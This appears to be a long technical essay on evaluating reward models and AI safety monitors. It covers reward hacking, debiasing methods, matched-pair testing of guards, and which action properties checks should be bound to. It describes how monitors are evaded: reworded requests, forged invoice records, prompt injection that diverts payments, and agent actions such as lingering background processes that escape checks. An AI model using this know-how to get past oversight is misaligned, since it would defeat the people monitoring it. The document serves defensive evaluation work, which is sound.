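### Why penalising length can backfire

The obvious fix for a bias towards long answers is to subtract points for length. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) tried this while training Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model, against a leading reward model. They subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens and ran each setting four times.

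| | No penalty | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (AUROC) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on open factual questions (TriviaQA) | 56% | 41% |

The penalty shortened the answers as intended, but the policy also became more confident and much less accurate. Training without the penalty had left confidence and accuracy unchanged, so the penalty caused the change. A likely reason is that expressing doubt takes extra words, which the penalty discourages, and reward models already score confident answers higher. Accuracy on a multiple-choice test did not change, so a developer who tracked only length and that test would have thought the fix had worked.

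Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution, and prove that sometimes no test on a fixed set of answers can detect it. They construct four cases that share a reward model, correction, test answers and true quality scores, and differ only in the policy's starting version. Any benchmark using those answers therefore gives all four cases the same score, but training improves the policy in one case and harms it in another. A developer can tell the cases apart only by optimising against the corrected reward and then measuring both the quality of the new answers and their other features, such as confidence. The researchers surveyed 30 published works on reducing bias, and none reported doing all of this.

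A correction can also reverse a bias instead of removing it. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) reports a correction based only on length that raised a reward model's accuracy on the hard RM-Bench pairs from 42.0% to 72.0%, but cut it on the easy pairs from 87.6% to 46.3%. The corrected model did better when the better answer was the plainer one. Its accuracy on a general benchmark, RewardBench 2, also fell by 9.4 points, probably because length had been a partly reliable sign of quality, since a longer answer may include steps or warnings that a shorter one leaves out.

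Other properties that seem superficial also carry information. Expressing doubt is useful when an answer may be wrong, and agreeing with the user is right when the user is right. Fein and colleagues tried to remove individual biases from a reward model by finding the direction for each one in the model's activations and subtracting it. This worked fairly well for length and doubt, but they could not reduce agreement with wrong suggestions without side effects such as reducing agreement with correct ones.

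### Pairs that differ in one quality

A developer can list the qualities that should count instead of the surface properties to suppress. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) introduced Crome, a method from Google DeepMind researchers that takes this approach. The researchers call these qualities causal attributes, because changing them should change how good an answer is. A language model names the attributes that matter for a question, such as factual accuracy or relevance, and then writes two kinds of extra training pair.

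In a causal pair, the answers differ mainly in one attribute. For example, the language model might add a factual error to an accurate explanation of why the sky is blue, changing as little else as possible. The original then counts as better. If the language model instead improves a weak answer, the new version counts as better.

A neutral pair is two answers placed under an unrelated question and treated as tied. For example, two explanations of the sky are both useless if the question is how to renew a passport. If a reward model still scores one higher, its score must depend on something other than how well the answer addresses the question, such as length or confidence, and training corrects this.

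The causal pairs use the Bradley–Terry loss. The neutral pairs use a loss that is lowest when the two scores are equal:

−½ [log σ(m) + log σ(−m)].

This loss is 0.69 at m = 0 and 1.13 when either answer leads by 2. The full training loss adds the two kinds with equal weight. The researchers keep only the extra pairs that an ordinary reward model gets wrong or is unsure about.

Srivastava and colleagues also tried producing ties with paraphrases, which change an answer's surface, but found them less useful than unrelated questions, partly because rewriting can change the content by accident. Qualities and surface features also tend to change together, since a clearer explanation may be longer. Pairing both versions with an unrelated question removes the value of the clarity and leaves the difference in length.

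The next table gives accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test, for reward models built on Gemma-2-9B and trained with the Bradley–Terry loss. RRM is an earlier method that also adds artificial pairs.

| | Standard training | RRM | Crome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 97.3% | 97.2% | 96.3% |
| Hard chat | 58.9% | 69.2% | 65.8% |
| Safety | 69.3% | 73.1% | 84.1% |
| Reasoning | 91.2% | 94.4% | 95.7% |
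| Average | 79.1% | 83.5% | 85.5% |

The gain in safety is large, but Crome did worse than RRM on hard chat. In a version of the reward model that compares two answers directly, Crome beat RRM by 1.3 points on hard chat and 5.3 on average. That version also beat RRM on 21 of 23 kinds of superficial change to the text, such as added punctuation or irrelevant comments.

Crome also did well in best-of-N selection, where GPT-4 compared the answers that different reward models had picked. With 4 candidates per question, Crome's choice won 28% of comparisons with a standard reward model's choice and lost 14%. With 32 candidates, it won 45% and lost 22%. Crome won about two thirds of the decided comparisons in both cases, so its advantage held under more selection pressure but did not increase. Its lead in percentage points grew because there were fewer ties.

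Crome depends on the language model naming the right attributes, and the extra pairs don't protect any attribute it leaves out. The tie label is also questionable when an answer is dangerous whatever the question. Detailed instructions for a weapon are still worse than a refusal, even if the question was about passports. The gain in safety suggests that these labels did little damage overall, but a developer could exclude such pairs.

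### Giving less weight to fragile examples

Liu and colleagues' method, DynaCF, changes how much the reward model learns from each existing preference pair, without adding new ones. Before training, it uses simple rules to produce several edited versions of the better answer, for example without headings, repetition or confident phrases. During training, it repeatedly measures how much these edits affect the current reward model.

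Let m be the original margin between the better and worse answers, and mₖ the margin after edit k. The margin change and the preference flip are

Δₖ = |m − mₖ|, and Fₖ = 1 if mₖ < 0, otherwise 0.

A flip means that the edited answer now scores below the worse one. The pair's sensitivity s is the average margin change plus a constant μ times the share of edits that cause a flip. The pair's usual loss is then multiplied by the weight

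w = max(0.1, 1 − s).

Suppose the margin m is 0.8 and two edits reduce it to 0.6 and −0.1. The changes are 0.2 and 0.9, averaging 0.55, and half of the edits flip the margin's sign. With μ = 0.2, s = 0.55 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.65, so the pair counts for only 35% of its normal weight. If neither edit had changed the margin, the pair would keep its full weight.

DynaCF raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy on the hard RM-Bench pairs from 41.3% to 50.0% and left its accuracy on the easy pairs almost unchanged (91.1%). Its safety score on the same benchmark rose from 80.5% to 88.7%. The larger Qwen3-8B gained less, going from 49.8% to 54.4% on the hard pairs. These are real improvements for about 12% more compute, but guessing would also score 50%, so DynaCF reduced the shortcut without removing it.

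When Liu and colleagues measured sensitivity only once, before training, the reward model performed worse than one trained without reweighting. An untrained reward model doesn't yet have the shortcuts, so its sensitivity is a poor predictor of which pairs will lead it to learn them.

The method also assumes that its edits leave quality unchanged. Liu and colleagues reject an edit to an ordinary answer if it shares less than 55% of its tokens with the original. For mathematics, the minimum is 85%, and the edit must keep every number. These checks help, but an edit that only deletes the word "not" would easily pass them. If an edit removes something useful, the margin should fall, and DynaCF then gives less weight to a good example. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this risk.

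### Separating the useful part of the representation

Yang and colleagues' method, CausalRM, instead changes the structure of the reward model. An ordinary reward model turns a prompt and answer into a long list of numbers and computes the score from the whole list. CausalRM first splits the information into z_c, which is meant to hold what matters for quality, and z_n, which is meant to hold everything else, such as length and style. It then computes the score from z_c alone.

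Training shapes this split with the usual preference loss, which makes z_c useful for predicting which answer is better, and a penalty that limits how much information z_c can hold. A second predictor is trained to predict the preference from z_n, while the rest of the network is trained to make that prediction fail. The network must also be able to reconstruct the original list from both parts together, so that it can't discard information.

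CausalRM ranked 70.1% of the mathematics pairs correctly, compared with 67.9% for the standard reward model. As with InfoRM, the difference was larger after optimisation, but in the opposite direction. A policy trained against CausalRM solved 74.0% of problems, compared with 67.8% for the standard reward model and 72.5% for GoalRM, the best of the other methods.

Yang and colleagues also planted a shortcut by adding an eager opening phrase to 80% of the better answers in the training data and 20% of the worse ones. They then tested the reward models on answers where the phrase was equally common in better and worse answers. The shortcut lowered the standard reward model's accuracy by 11.4 points, InfoRM's by 4.0 and CausalRM's by 1.7. The researchers describe this as a test of sycophancy, but it tests only a stock phrase, and agreement with a user's mistaken belief is much harder to separate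 from quality.

It is also unclear why CausalRM works as well as it does. It learns what is relevant to quality from the preference labels alone. If length or an opening phrase helps to predict those labels, the preference loss encourages z_c to encode it, and the second predictor discourages z_n from encoding it. Only the limit on information in z_c counteracts this. Crome's extra pairs give the reward model evidence that length and quality differ, but CausalRM has no such evidence.

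### Who searches for the gap?

Reward models and misuse classifiers fail for the same underlying reason, but the search for their failures is quite different.

| | Misuse classifier | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Who searches | People who want harmful help, sometimes with automated tools | The training process, with no intent |
| Result of each try | Usually an answer or a refusal | A numerical score |
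| Limit on tries | Time, money and account bans | The developer's computing budget |
| Who sees the tries | The service, unless the attacker practises on a private copy | The developer |
| Effect of success | The attacker gets harmful help and can reuse the method | The new model has the habit for all its users |

Training is a very thorough search. If one answer in a thousand exploits a flaw in the reward model, a best-of-64 selection has a 6% chance of including such an answer, while 10,000 samples almost certainly include one. Training then makes that kind of answer more common in later samples. Because the score is numerical, even a small gain from slightly longer answers is enough to push the policy toward longer answers, even if no single answer looks like a success.

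The developer's main advantage is that a training run keeps every answer and score in one place, whereas an attacker can hide steps in separate accounts. The developer can also fix the reward and train again before release. According to *Reward Hacking*, Anthropic reviewed several hundred thousand training transcripts for Mythos Preview, using tools that summarise them in stages. These tools are also monitors, and may miss cheating that looks like ordinary work.

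A developer can therefore have the record of a problem and still miss it. OpenAI had all the answers that its Nerdy reward favoured, but it began to investigate after users complained, and it found the cause after GPT-5.5 had started training. Anthropic admits that its pre-release tests gave no warning of the severe misbehaviour behind a series of cybersecurity incidents. It also expects reward hacking to become harder to reduce as models advance, and is fixing or removing the training environments that encourage it.

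Developers can also search for a reward model's mistakes before training against it. In *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2025) use the reward model's own scores to do this. They have a language model that normally gives good answers write a new one, choosing at each step a likely next token that keeps the reward low. The result should be a good answer with a bad score. A similar search with a badly behaved model finds bad answers with good scores. They then add these answers to the reward model's training data with the correct preference.

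The search for variants covered only 5% of the training pairs, yet the retrained reward models lost less accuracy on average when test answers contained padding, repetition, capital letters or misspellings. The method was better than general-purpose rewriting at finding good answers with bad scores. It was only about as good as the alternatives at finding bad answers with good scores, which are the kind that training exploits.

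## How can one find out what a monitor really depends on?

Pathmanathan and Huang's search finds answers that a reward model scores wrongly, but it doesn't identify which property caused the errors. An overrated answer may be long, confident and neatly formatted at once. Matched pairs can separate these properties, because the two cases in a pair differ in one chosen respect. If the monitor's verdict differs between the two cases, that difference is the likely cause.

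A defender needs to test the monitor on two kinds of paired cases. In a surface pair, the harm stays the same and a property that shouldn't matter changes, as when the same harmful request appears in blunt and indirect wording. In a harm pair, the property stays the same and the harm changes, as when an agent uses the same tool to pay $100 either to the account on a bill or to an attacker's account. A monitor that tracks harm should keep its verdict within surface pairs and change it within harm pairs. Using either kind alone can mislead. For example, a monitor that passes everything does perfectly on surface pairs because it never changes its verdict.

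### From film reviews to safety tests

Researchers developed this method for ordinary text classifiers. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, paid people to edit negative film reviews to be positive, and positive ones to be negative, with no unnecessary changes. A small neural network trained on original reviews classified 79.3% of original test reviews correctly but only 55.7% of the edited ones, where guessing would score 50%. It had relied partly on words that merely accompany an opinion, such as mentions of a film's genre. Training on both versions raised its accuracy to 81.7% on original reviews and 92.0% on edited ones.

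Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, defined the idea more formally. A contrast set is a group of cases close to one test case, most of which have a different correct label. Experts wrote contrast sets for ten datasets, and models' scores fell by up to 25%. They also proposed a stricter score, contrast consistency, which gives a model credit only if it gets every case in a set right. Under this score, a monitor that flags everything gets no credit on a collection of harm pairs, even though it is right on half of the cases.

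Builders of safety tests have since adopted the method. *Membrane* (2026), which describes a defence for agents, calls it the established way to test for unnecessary refusals. In *SafetyPairs*, Helbling, Palaskar and colleagues (2025) applied it to monitors that judge images. They made 1,510 pairs by editing unsafe images to remove the feature that made them unsafe. They then asked general vision-language models to judge both versions under a written policy. All eight models in their main comparison were less accurate on these images than on ordinary safety images, by 0.2 to 5.0 percentage points. When a model got a pair wrong, it most often called both images safe. The models, such as GPT-4o, are now old.

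Some harm pairs differ by a single word. *Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost* (2026) combines a photograph of a railing at a cliff edge with a question about standing either behind the railing or beyond it.

*Safety Reconstructed* used surface pairs to test guards that judge a model's reply. Each pair kept the same safe reply and changed only the user's prompt. The verdict changed in 6% of cases for the paper's own guard and in about 30% for WildGuard and several others, so those guards were partly judging the prompt. A changed verdict is an error only if the reply is safe after both prompts, so the pairs can't use replies such as "Yes, go ahead", whose safety depends on the prompt.

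### The procedure

1. List the candidate properties. Start with what the monitor receives, because its verdict can't depend on anything missing from its input. Past errors may suggest other properties, as may words that appear mostly under one label in the training data. The list for a guard model might include topic, bluntness, length, language and the position of the harmful passage in a long text.
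2. Build surface pairs and harm pairs for each property. The surface pairs should include both harmful and harmless cases, and the harm pairs should cover each value of the property. Write them without looking at the monitor's verdicts, because choosing pairs that fool it would exaggerate the fault. A smaller control set, in which a writer rewords the text but changes neither the property nor the harm, measures how often rewording alone changes the verdict.
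3. Have people check each pair without seeing the monitor's verdicts. They should judge separately whether the harm changed and whether the property changed. Automatic checks are not enough. Helbling and colleagues had to reject 23% of the edited images that passed theirs.
4. Set the threshold on ordinary harmless traffic, then leave it alone. The pairs contain far more borderline cases than real traffic does, so a threshold tuned on them could have a very different false-positive rate in use. The traffic sample must also be large. If a monitor flags 1% of 500 prompts, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.4% to 2.3%. With 10,000 prompts, the range is 0.8% to 1.2%.
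5. Count the pairs in which the verdict changes, and record the direction of each change. Confirm the result on new pairs. *Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost* built 46 of its text pairs only after fixing all its analyses.

The work is manageable for most properties. Gardner and colleagues estimate that an expert can write about 1,000 good test cases in a week. Pairs about the most dangerous subjects are harder to make, because few people can judge them and language models may refuse to write them.

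### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative. A defender wants to know whether four monitors depend on blunt wording, so they build 200 surface pairs and 200 harm pairs, all from different requests. The surface pairs are half harmful and half harmless, and the harm pairs are half blunt and half indirect. Each monitor's threshold flags 1% of ordinary traffic.

Monitor C changes its verdict in 168 of the 200 surface pairs, so its change rate p is 84%. A standard 95% confidence interval for a proportion, the Wilson interval, is

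[p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n),

where n = 200 and z = 1.96. This gives a range of 78% to 88%. Monitor C changes its verdict in only 24 harm pairs, or 12%, with a range of 8% to 17%. The table gives the same calculation for all four monitors.

| Monitor | Verdict changed in surface pairs | Verdict changed in harm pairs | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10, or 5% (3% to 9%) | 178, or 89% (84% to 93%) | Tracks harm |
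| B | 60, or 30% (24% to 37%) | 130, or 65% (58% to 71%) | Depends on both harm and bluntness |
| C | 168, or 84% (78% to 88%) | 24, or 12% (8% to 17%) | Tracks bluntness |
| D | 6, or 3% (1% to 6%) | 8, or 4% (2% to 8%) | Responds to neither |

The direction of the changes matters too. Suppose monitor C flagged only the harmful request in 14 of its 24 changed harm pairs and only the harmless one in the other 10. If both directions were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur 54% of the time, so these changes are no evidence that the monitor recognises harm. This calculation is an exact McNemar test, which *ICAT* (2026) uses for video models that predict physical accidents. With Veo 3.1, 15 of 68 pairs showed an accident only in the risky version and one only in the safe version, which is strong evidence that the model responds to the risk.

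Monitor B's totals need breaking down. Suppose 58 of its 60 changes in surface pairs were on harmful requests and two on harmless ones, and that it changed its verdict in 93 of the 100 blunt harm pairs but only 37 of the 100 indirect ones. Monitor B is then detecting harm rather than bluntness itself, but mostly when the wording is plain, as Qwen3Guard did in Karne's tests of explicitness. If the defender had made only blunt harm pairs, monitor B would have looked about as good as monitor A.

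Monitor D is the hardest to interpret. Its threshold may be too high for any of these cases, in which case its scores will change within pairs but stay below the threshold. It may depend on a property that no pair changed, or it may not receive the relevant input. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, describe guards that pass every case when it is in a format they can't read. If such a guard is tested only on harmful cases, it looks inaccurate. Adding harmless counterparts shows that it gives the same verdict whatever the content. Four of the six video models in *ICAT* never showed an accident in either version, and the paper concludes that the test can't show whether they are sensitive to the risk.

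### Which cases should count

Separating refused requests from answered ones, as Karne does, can change which of two monitors looks better. For example, a model might refuse 900 of 1,000 harmful requests and answer the other 100.

| | Flagged, of the 900 refused | Flagged, of the 100 answered | Overall recall | Harmful answers that get through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor X | 880 | 20 | 90% | 80 |
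| Monitor Y | 450 | 90 | 54% | 10 |

Monitor X has much higher recall, but the system using it gives eight times as many harmful answers. A better score for a monitor is therefore not evidence of a safer system unless the score is measured on the requests the model would answer. The refused requests are still worth recording separately, because a later version of the model may answer them.

Adding up all refusals hides the same problem. In one comparison by Zhang and colleagues, two protected systems refused 100 and 91 of the same 100 harmful requests. The guard blocked 99 of the requests in the first system and none in the second, where all 91 refusals came from the model. Evaluators can count the two kinds of refusal separately without extra work, because a guard's block replaces the model's reply. But the guard's share of the refusals can overstate the harm it prevents, since the model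 might have refused some of the blocked requests too. To find out how many, evaluators need to run the same requests with the guard switched off.

*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* graded the model's answers instead of counting blocked attempts. Under one class of attack, 74% of attempts on the undefended model produced harmful answers (95% confidence interval 69% to 79%). Five of the six defences that were not guard models left the rate within that interval, while the guard model reduced it to 3%.

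The language model grading the answers refused to grade 240 of the 8,003, and a second grader found that 167 of those were harmful. Counting all 240 as harmless would have made attacks look 7 to 9 percentage points less successful against each defence.

Tests of agents should count only actions that would take effect, because an agent may say it has leaked a file when the email was never sent. *GreyZone* (2026), a benchmark of attacks on agents, requires evidence that protected information reached an unauthorised recipient. It also separates failed attacks from runs with too little evidence, because a timeout doesn't show that the agent resisted the attack.

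A judge that reads only the agent's record can miss many of the harms that occurred. Setia, Neekhra and Gupta (2026), in *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge That Reads the World*, gave a second judge access to the files and accounts that the agent might have changed. In two simulated environments, the two judges together found 94% of confirmed harms, compared with 53% for the judge that read only the record. In a third, the figures were 77% and 67%. Combining judges in this way can only add alarms, so the combination also needs testing for false alarms on harmless runs.

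To label a pair of actions, a defender can run each one in a sealed copy of the system with the monitor off and inspect what changed. The defender should then test the monitor using only the information available before the action, because that is all the monitor has to work from in use.

Even an accurate count of harmful answers or actions is not an estimate of risk, because it leaves out how many people would try, how much effort they would spend and how much damage each success would do. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) says the field has no systematic way to turn the results of safeguard tests into risk estimates. It proposes one in the form of a safety case, a structured argument that the risk stays below a stated level.

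### What matched pairs leave open

Few pairs differ in only one respect. The question about the railing comes close, but most harms don't depend on a single word. In Helbling and colleagues' study, 72% of the attempted edits failed the automatic check, and later rejections left only about one in five. The researchers edited images only from unsafe to safe, because an unsafe image usually has one unsafe feature to remove, while a safe image can become unsafe in many ways.

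Harmful requests and their harmless twins can also differ in ways other than harm, and a guard can use those differences to tell them apart. The plan for each of the 155,769 harmless twins in *HaloGuard 1.0* names four to six real laws, court cases, agencies or similar facts. If the harmful requests rarely mention such facts, a guard that had learned this difference would appear to track harm in a test built the same way.

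A defender can look for such leaks by measuring the other listed properties in both halves of the pairs. *Multi-Tier Edge Triage* (2026), which tests guards for medical assistants, matched the halves on topic and length. In one set of 1,800 pairs, the unsafe requests averaged 123.5 characters and the harmless ones 123.8.

A broader check is to hide the decisive information from a simple classifier and see whether it can still tell the two halves of the test set apart. Kaushik and colleagues discuss a classifier that had to decide how two sentences were related but received only the second one. It was right 69% of the time, compared with about a third for guessing among the three possible answers. After training on data that included edited pairs, a classifier that received only the second sentence did little better than guessing. For payments, the equivalent check is to hide the recipient.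 If a classifier can still separate diverted payments from ordinary ones in the test set, something else differs between them.

Language models make pairs easy to write, but if a model writes only the harmless halves, a monitor can use the model's style to tell them from the harmful ones. *Multi-Tier Edge Triage* avoids this by having the same model write both halves. Both may still be unlike what real users write, as Karne's indirect requests may be, so a change rate measured on them may not hold in use. Testing a small set of pairs based on real messages would show whether it does.

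The test's most serious limit is that it covers only the properties on the list. Gardner and colleagues say that contrast sets can show that a model is wrong near a given case but can't confirm that it is right, because nobody can label every nearby case. Harm pairs have the same limit. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2021) analyses datasets in which several features determine the label but the edits change only a few of them, which can easily happen when editors follow simple patterns. When Kaushik and colleagues gave the same review to two people, the parts they changed overlapped by only about 25%, so there were many ways to reverse an opinion. If every harmful payment in a test goes to the wrong recipient, a monitor that checks recipients will score perfectly, but the test won't show whether it would catch a bill paid twice.

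A low change rate is also an average over pairs that nobody designed to defeat the monitor. If each rewording of a harmful request had an independent 5% chance of getting past the monitor, someone who tried 20 rewordings would have a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. Monitor A's 5% is therefore weak evidence of how well the monitor would work against a determined attacker.

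## Which properties should a defender bind checks to?

Matched pairs show which property a monitor depends on, but the defender still has to decide which property it should depend on. One way to decide is to start from how a miss happens. Let A be the set of values of the checked property f that a monitor allows. An attacker succeeds by producing a harmful action x with f(x) in A. A good property makes such actions impossible or expensive. The monitor must also read the true value of f, and read it before the damage is done. Finally, A must contain nearly all harmless actions, or nobody will keep the monitor switched on. This gives five criteria:

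1. The harm cannot occur while the property keeps a harmless value.
2. An attacker cannot set the property freely, or pays for doing so.
3. The check can observe the property.
4. The values that raise an alarm are rare in harmless traffic.
5. The property reveals the harm in time to act.

For every property examined so far, an attacker can do some kind of harm while keeping the property at a harmless value. It therefore matters how hard this is for the attacker, which it wouldn't if every harmful action changed the property.

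### Harm has to change the property

When the attack on the camera program sent a photograph to an outsider, the types of system call stayed the same but the destination had to change. Similarly, ToolFence stopped far more attacks when it tied each argument of a tool call to an approved value or source, because an attacker can't divert a payment without changing the recipient.

Tong, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features*, studied detectors of malicious PDF files. They call a feature "conserved" if changing it alone would break the attack. For example, removing the tag that marks a file's JavaScript code may disable the attack. They trained detectors against simulated attacks that changed the features directly. Two detectors that read a file's structure remained weak against real altered files until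 the researchers stopped the simulated attacks from changing conserved features.

Standard statistical methods did not find the conserved features, probably because such methods select features that separate harmful examples from harmless ones. A feature that an attack needs may also be common in harmless files. To find what a harm requires, the defender has to work out how the harm happens.

The criterion fails when the same harm can happen in another way. For example, an attacker can create a scheduled task on Windows through the command line, through PowerShell or by editing the registry, and a rule for one method may miss the others. Security teams often colour an attack technique green on a chart if any rule is labelled with it, which can hide these gaps. *Beyond the Heatmap* (Feffer, 2026) proposes counting how many of a technique's known implementations the rules detect. If there are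 eight and the rules detect two, the coverage is reported as 2/8.

A defender can make the same list for payments. In the ToolFence comparison, a check on where the account number came from covers only one of the four harmful payments, the one to the wrong account. The count also depends on how complete the list is, and the list can't include methods that nobody has thought of.

### The attacker should have to pay

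The Center for Threat-Informed Defense, a research centre at MITRE, ranks detection rules on five levels by how hard they are to evade. The lowest level covers values that an attacker can change trivially, such as a file name. The second covers features of tools that attackers bring with them, and the third covers features of tools already on the machine. The fourth covers behaviour that some ways of carrying out an attack require, and the fifth covers behaviour that every way requires.

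The Center describes a rule for detecting AdFind, a program that attackers use to explore a company's network. The rule raised an alarm if the command contained certain arguments and the file was called adfind.exe. An attacker would have to modify the program's source code to change the arguments, but could defeat the rule by renaming the file. The Center's improved rule instead checks the original name stored inside the program, which is harder to alter.

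An attacker can evade an alarm that requires several signs at once by removing whichever sign is easiest to remove. Requiring several conditions for a permission makes it harder to obtain, because the attacker must satisfy all of them.

Rewording a request to a language model takes almost no effort, as Karne's softened requests showed, although elaborate disguises can make the model's answers worse. Because wording is easy to change, Anthropic removes the agent's own explanations from the input of Claude Code's command monitor, so that the agent can't persuade the monitor to approve something.

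*Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* (Zanolini, 2026) compared free text with evidence that an attacker has to forge. Twelve monitors, built from four small models, judged whether an agent should make a payment. Each monitor read one of three records: the invoice, the company's own vendor record or the supplier's website. All twelve also read a note in which the agent justified the payment. In the main study, no note got its target monitor to approve more than 8.3% of the frauds used to develop that note. The attacks that reliably got frauds approved used one of the records, and they fooled only monitors that read that record.

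Free text was more effective at blocking correct payments. Notes with false warnings often made the small models reject them, and hiding the notes almost eliminated these rejections. A property can therefore resist one kind of manipulation and still be vulnerable to another.

How hard a property is to change also depends on who is attacking. An outsider may struggle to alter an invoice, but a dishonest supplier can write any account number on it. A model in training can easily make its answers longer, which is why length is a poor property for a reward model to depend on.

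### Which actions can a check observe?

A monitor can't enforce a rule about recipients if the payment never passes through it. *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and U, 2026) lists 15 paths by which an agent's decision can take effect, including tool calls, direct network connections, background processes and scheduled jobs. It then identifies which of these paths a monitor can check from each of eight placements, counting no monitor as one of the eight.

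| Placement | Paths always checked (of 15) | What the check can inspect |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Nothing |
| Gateway for tool calls sent over HTTP | 1 | Full content of the request |
| The same, with direct network access blocked | 1 | Full content of the request |
| The same, with local tool calls also sent through the gateway | 3 | Full content of the request |
| The agent software's own permission system | 5 | Tool name, arguments and session |
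| Permission system plus gateway | 5 | All of the above |
| Policy engine inside the agent software | 5 | Argument values |
| Kernel (the core of the operating system) | 13 | File paths, network addresses and process history |

Some of the other paths are checked only in certain deployments, and blocking network access closes one path without checking it. Five of the 15 paths escape checks placed anywhere outside the kernel, so adding more checks outside the kernel doesn't help with those five. One of them is a program that keeps running after the agent's command has finished. The permission system checks the command that started the program but not what the program does later.

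A check in the kernel covers the most paths but gives the least information about what an action means. It may record that a program opened a file or contacted an address, but not which tool the agent called or what the user asked for. It also picks up activity from unrelated programs. A defender who wants to know whether money moved and whether the user wanted it to move needs checks in two places.

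Real products may cover less than their placement allows. Toyoda and colleagues tested ActPlane, a kernel-level monitor, on 15 actions. It checked seven and missed eight, including all seven tool calls, because it had no hooks for them. The tests used only four of the 15 paths, so most of the table comes from analysing the designs. An action counted as checked if it reached the monitor, whether or not the monitor then made the right decision.

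### Most alarms are false when harm is rare

Let π be the share of actions that are harmful, R the recall and F the false-positive rate. The precision of a monitor, the share of its alarms that are correct, is

precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F).

Suppose 1 action in 10,000 is harmful and the false-positive rate is 1%. Among a million actions, 100 are harmful and 999,900 are harmless. A monitor with perfect recall raises 100 correct alarms and 9,999 false ones, so its precision is 0.99%. With 70% recall, precision falls to 0.7%. For half of the alarms to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to be about 0.01%, even with perfect recall.

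Narrowing a monitor's scope can improve its precision. If all 100 harmful actions are payments, and payments make up 50,000 of the million actions, a monitor that checks only payments raises 499 false alarms at the same 1% rate, and its precision rises to 16.7%. Here the tool's name is a good way to choose which actions to check more closely, much like the topic gate for biology, though it is still a bad basis for a verdict.

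False alarms do more damage when people have to review them. Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to work with a coding agent and replaced one of its permission requests with a clearly dangerous command. The testers blocked it 13.6% of the time, while Claude Code's monitor blocked 89% of the same commands. People blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have cared less than real users would. But the decline suggests that people review harmful cases less carefully when a check often interrupts them with harmless ones.

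A false alarm is less disruptive if the agent can carry on without human help. When Claude Code's monitor blocks a command, the agent receives the reason and usually finds another way to continue.

Properties that are hard for an attacker to change are often common in honest use too. According to the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Definitions*, precision is high for easily changed signs, such as the fingerprint of a particular malicious file, and harder to achieve for behaviour that attackers can't avoid. The payment frauds in the earlier examples all use the payment tool, as does every honest payment. A defender can check for the unavoidable action combined with a detail that is unusual in honest use, such as an account number from an unapproved source.

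The detail a check is bound to must be unusual in the defender's own traffic. The influence score that Ahad and colleagues tested reacted strongly to legitimate lookups, so it would raise many false alarms for an agent that looks up account numbers all day.

### When the evidence arrives

The median harm window was two messages in the injection attacks that Pramod and colleagues studied. A check on a tool call's arguments works within such a short window because the recipient is fixed before the money is sent.

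Checks on running totals give later warning. If a company limits an agent's spending to $1,000 a day and an attacker takes $100 at a time, ten payments go through before the limit blocks the eleventh. The limit only caps the loss, but it is still worth having, particularly if the bank can reverse recent payments.

Warnings can also come too early, as they often did in the decomposition attacks. A defender can respond to early evidence, such as a draft of a fraudulent email, by monitoring more closely, and block only an attempt to send it.

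### What explicit rules catch

Explicit rules let a defender state exactly which properties an action must have. Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, wrote such rules in Lean, a programming language for mathematical proofs that a computer can check. LEANGUARD reads every proposed tool call and allows it only if at least one rule permits it, every requirement holds and no prohibition applies. Missing or malformed data also blocks the call. Sankar and colleagues sort violations into five kinds.

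| Violation | Example | What catches it |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid call | An unknown tool or a missing field | A check of the call's format |
| Wrong state | Cancelling a flight that has already left | A condition on current records |
| Wrong order | Cancelling a flight before looking up its details | A condition on earlier events |
| No authority | Changing another customer's order, or acting without confirmation | A rule on ownership, permission or consent |
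| Prohibited action | Cancelling a non-refundable ticket | A rule that the customer's approval can't override |

Conditions on earlier events can require that something happened just before, happened at some point in the past, or has held continuously since another event. LEANGUARD also records an approved call before the tool runs, so an agent can't repeat a single-use action while the result of the first attempt is unknown.

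The researchers tested five small and medium-sized Qwen models on customer-service tasks. Without LEANGUARD, the agents made at least 33 calls that the rules forbid. With it, they made none. This is limited evidence, because the same rules both define violations and block them. As a more independent test, a language model judged whether the agents had broken the original written policy. It flagged 9.7% of conversations without LEANGUARD, and 6.5% when the agents had LEANGUARD and received an explanation of each block. Task success changed little, from 72.7% to 70.9%.

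Results under attack depended heavily on how much the rules allowed. In a second benchmark, the agents were allowed to read data but not change anything. The success rate of direct prompt injection fell from 57.9% to 5.9%, but completion of harmless tasks also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%. In telecoms, where harmless tasks rarely required changes, attack success fell from 55.1% to 2.4% and task completion stayed at about 75%. The overall drop in attacks is therefore weak evidence of how well a usable set of rules would work.

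LEANGUARD cannot detect harm in the text of a reply. On customer-service and travel tasks, attacks that do harm through the reply still succeeded in 30.2% of cases, compared with 41.0% without LEANGUARD. Five kinds of direct attack on medical agents, including manipulated diagnoses and ignored allergies, still had success rates between 21.4% and 37.0%. An agent can give a false diagnosis without calling a tool, so it can give a patient dangerous advice without breaking any rule about tool calls.

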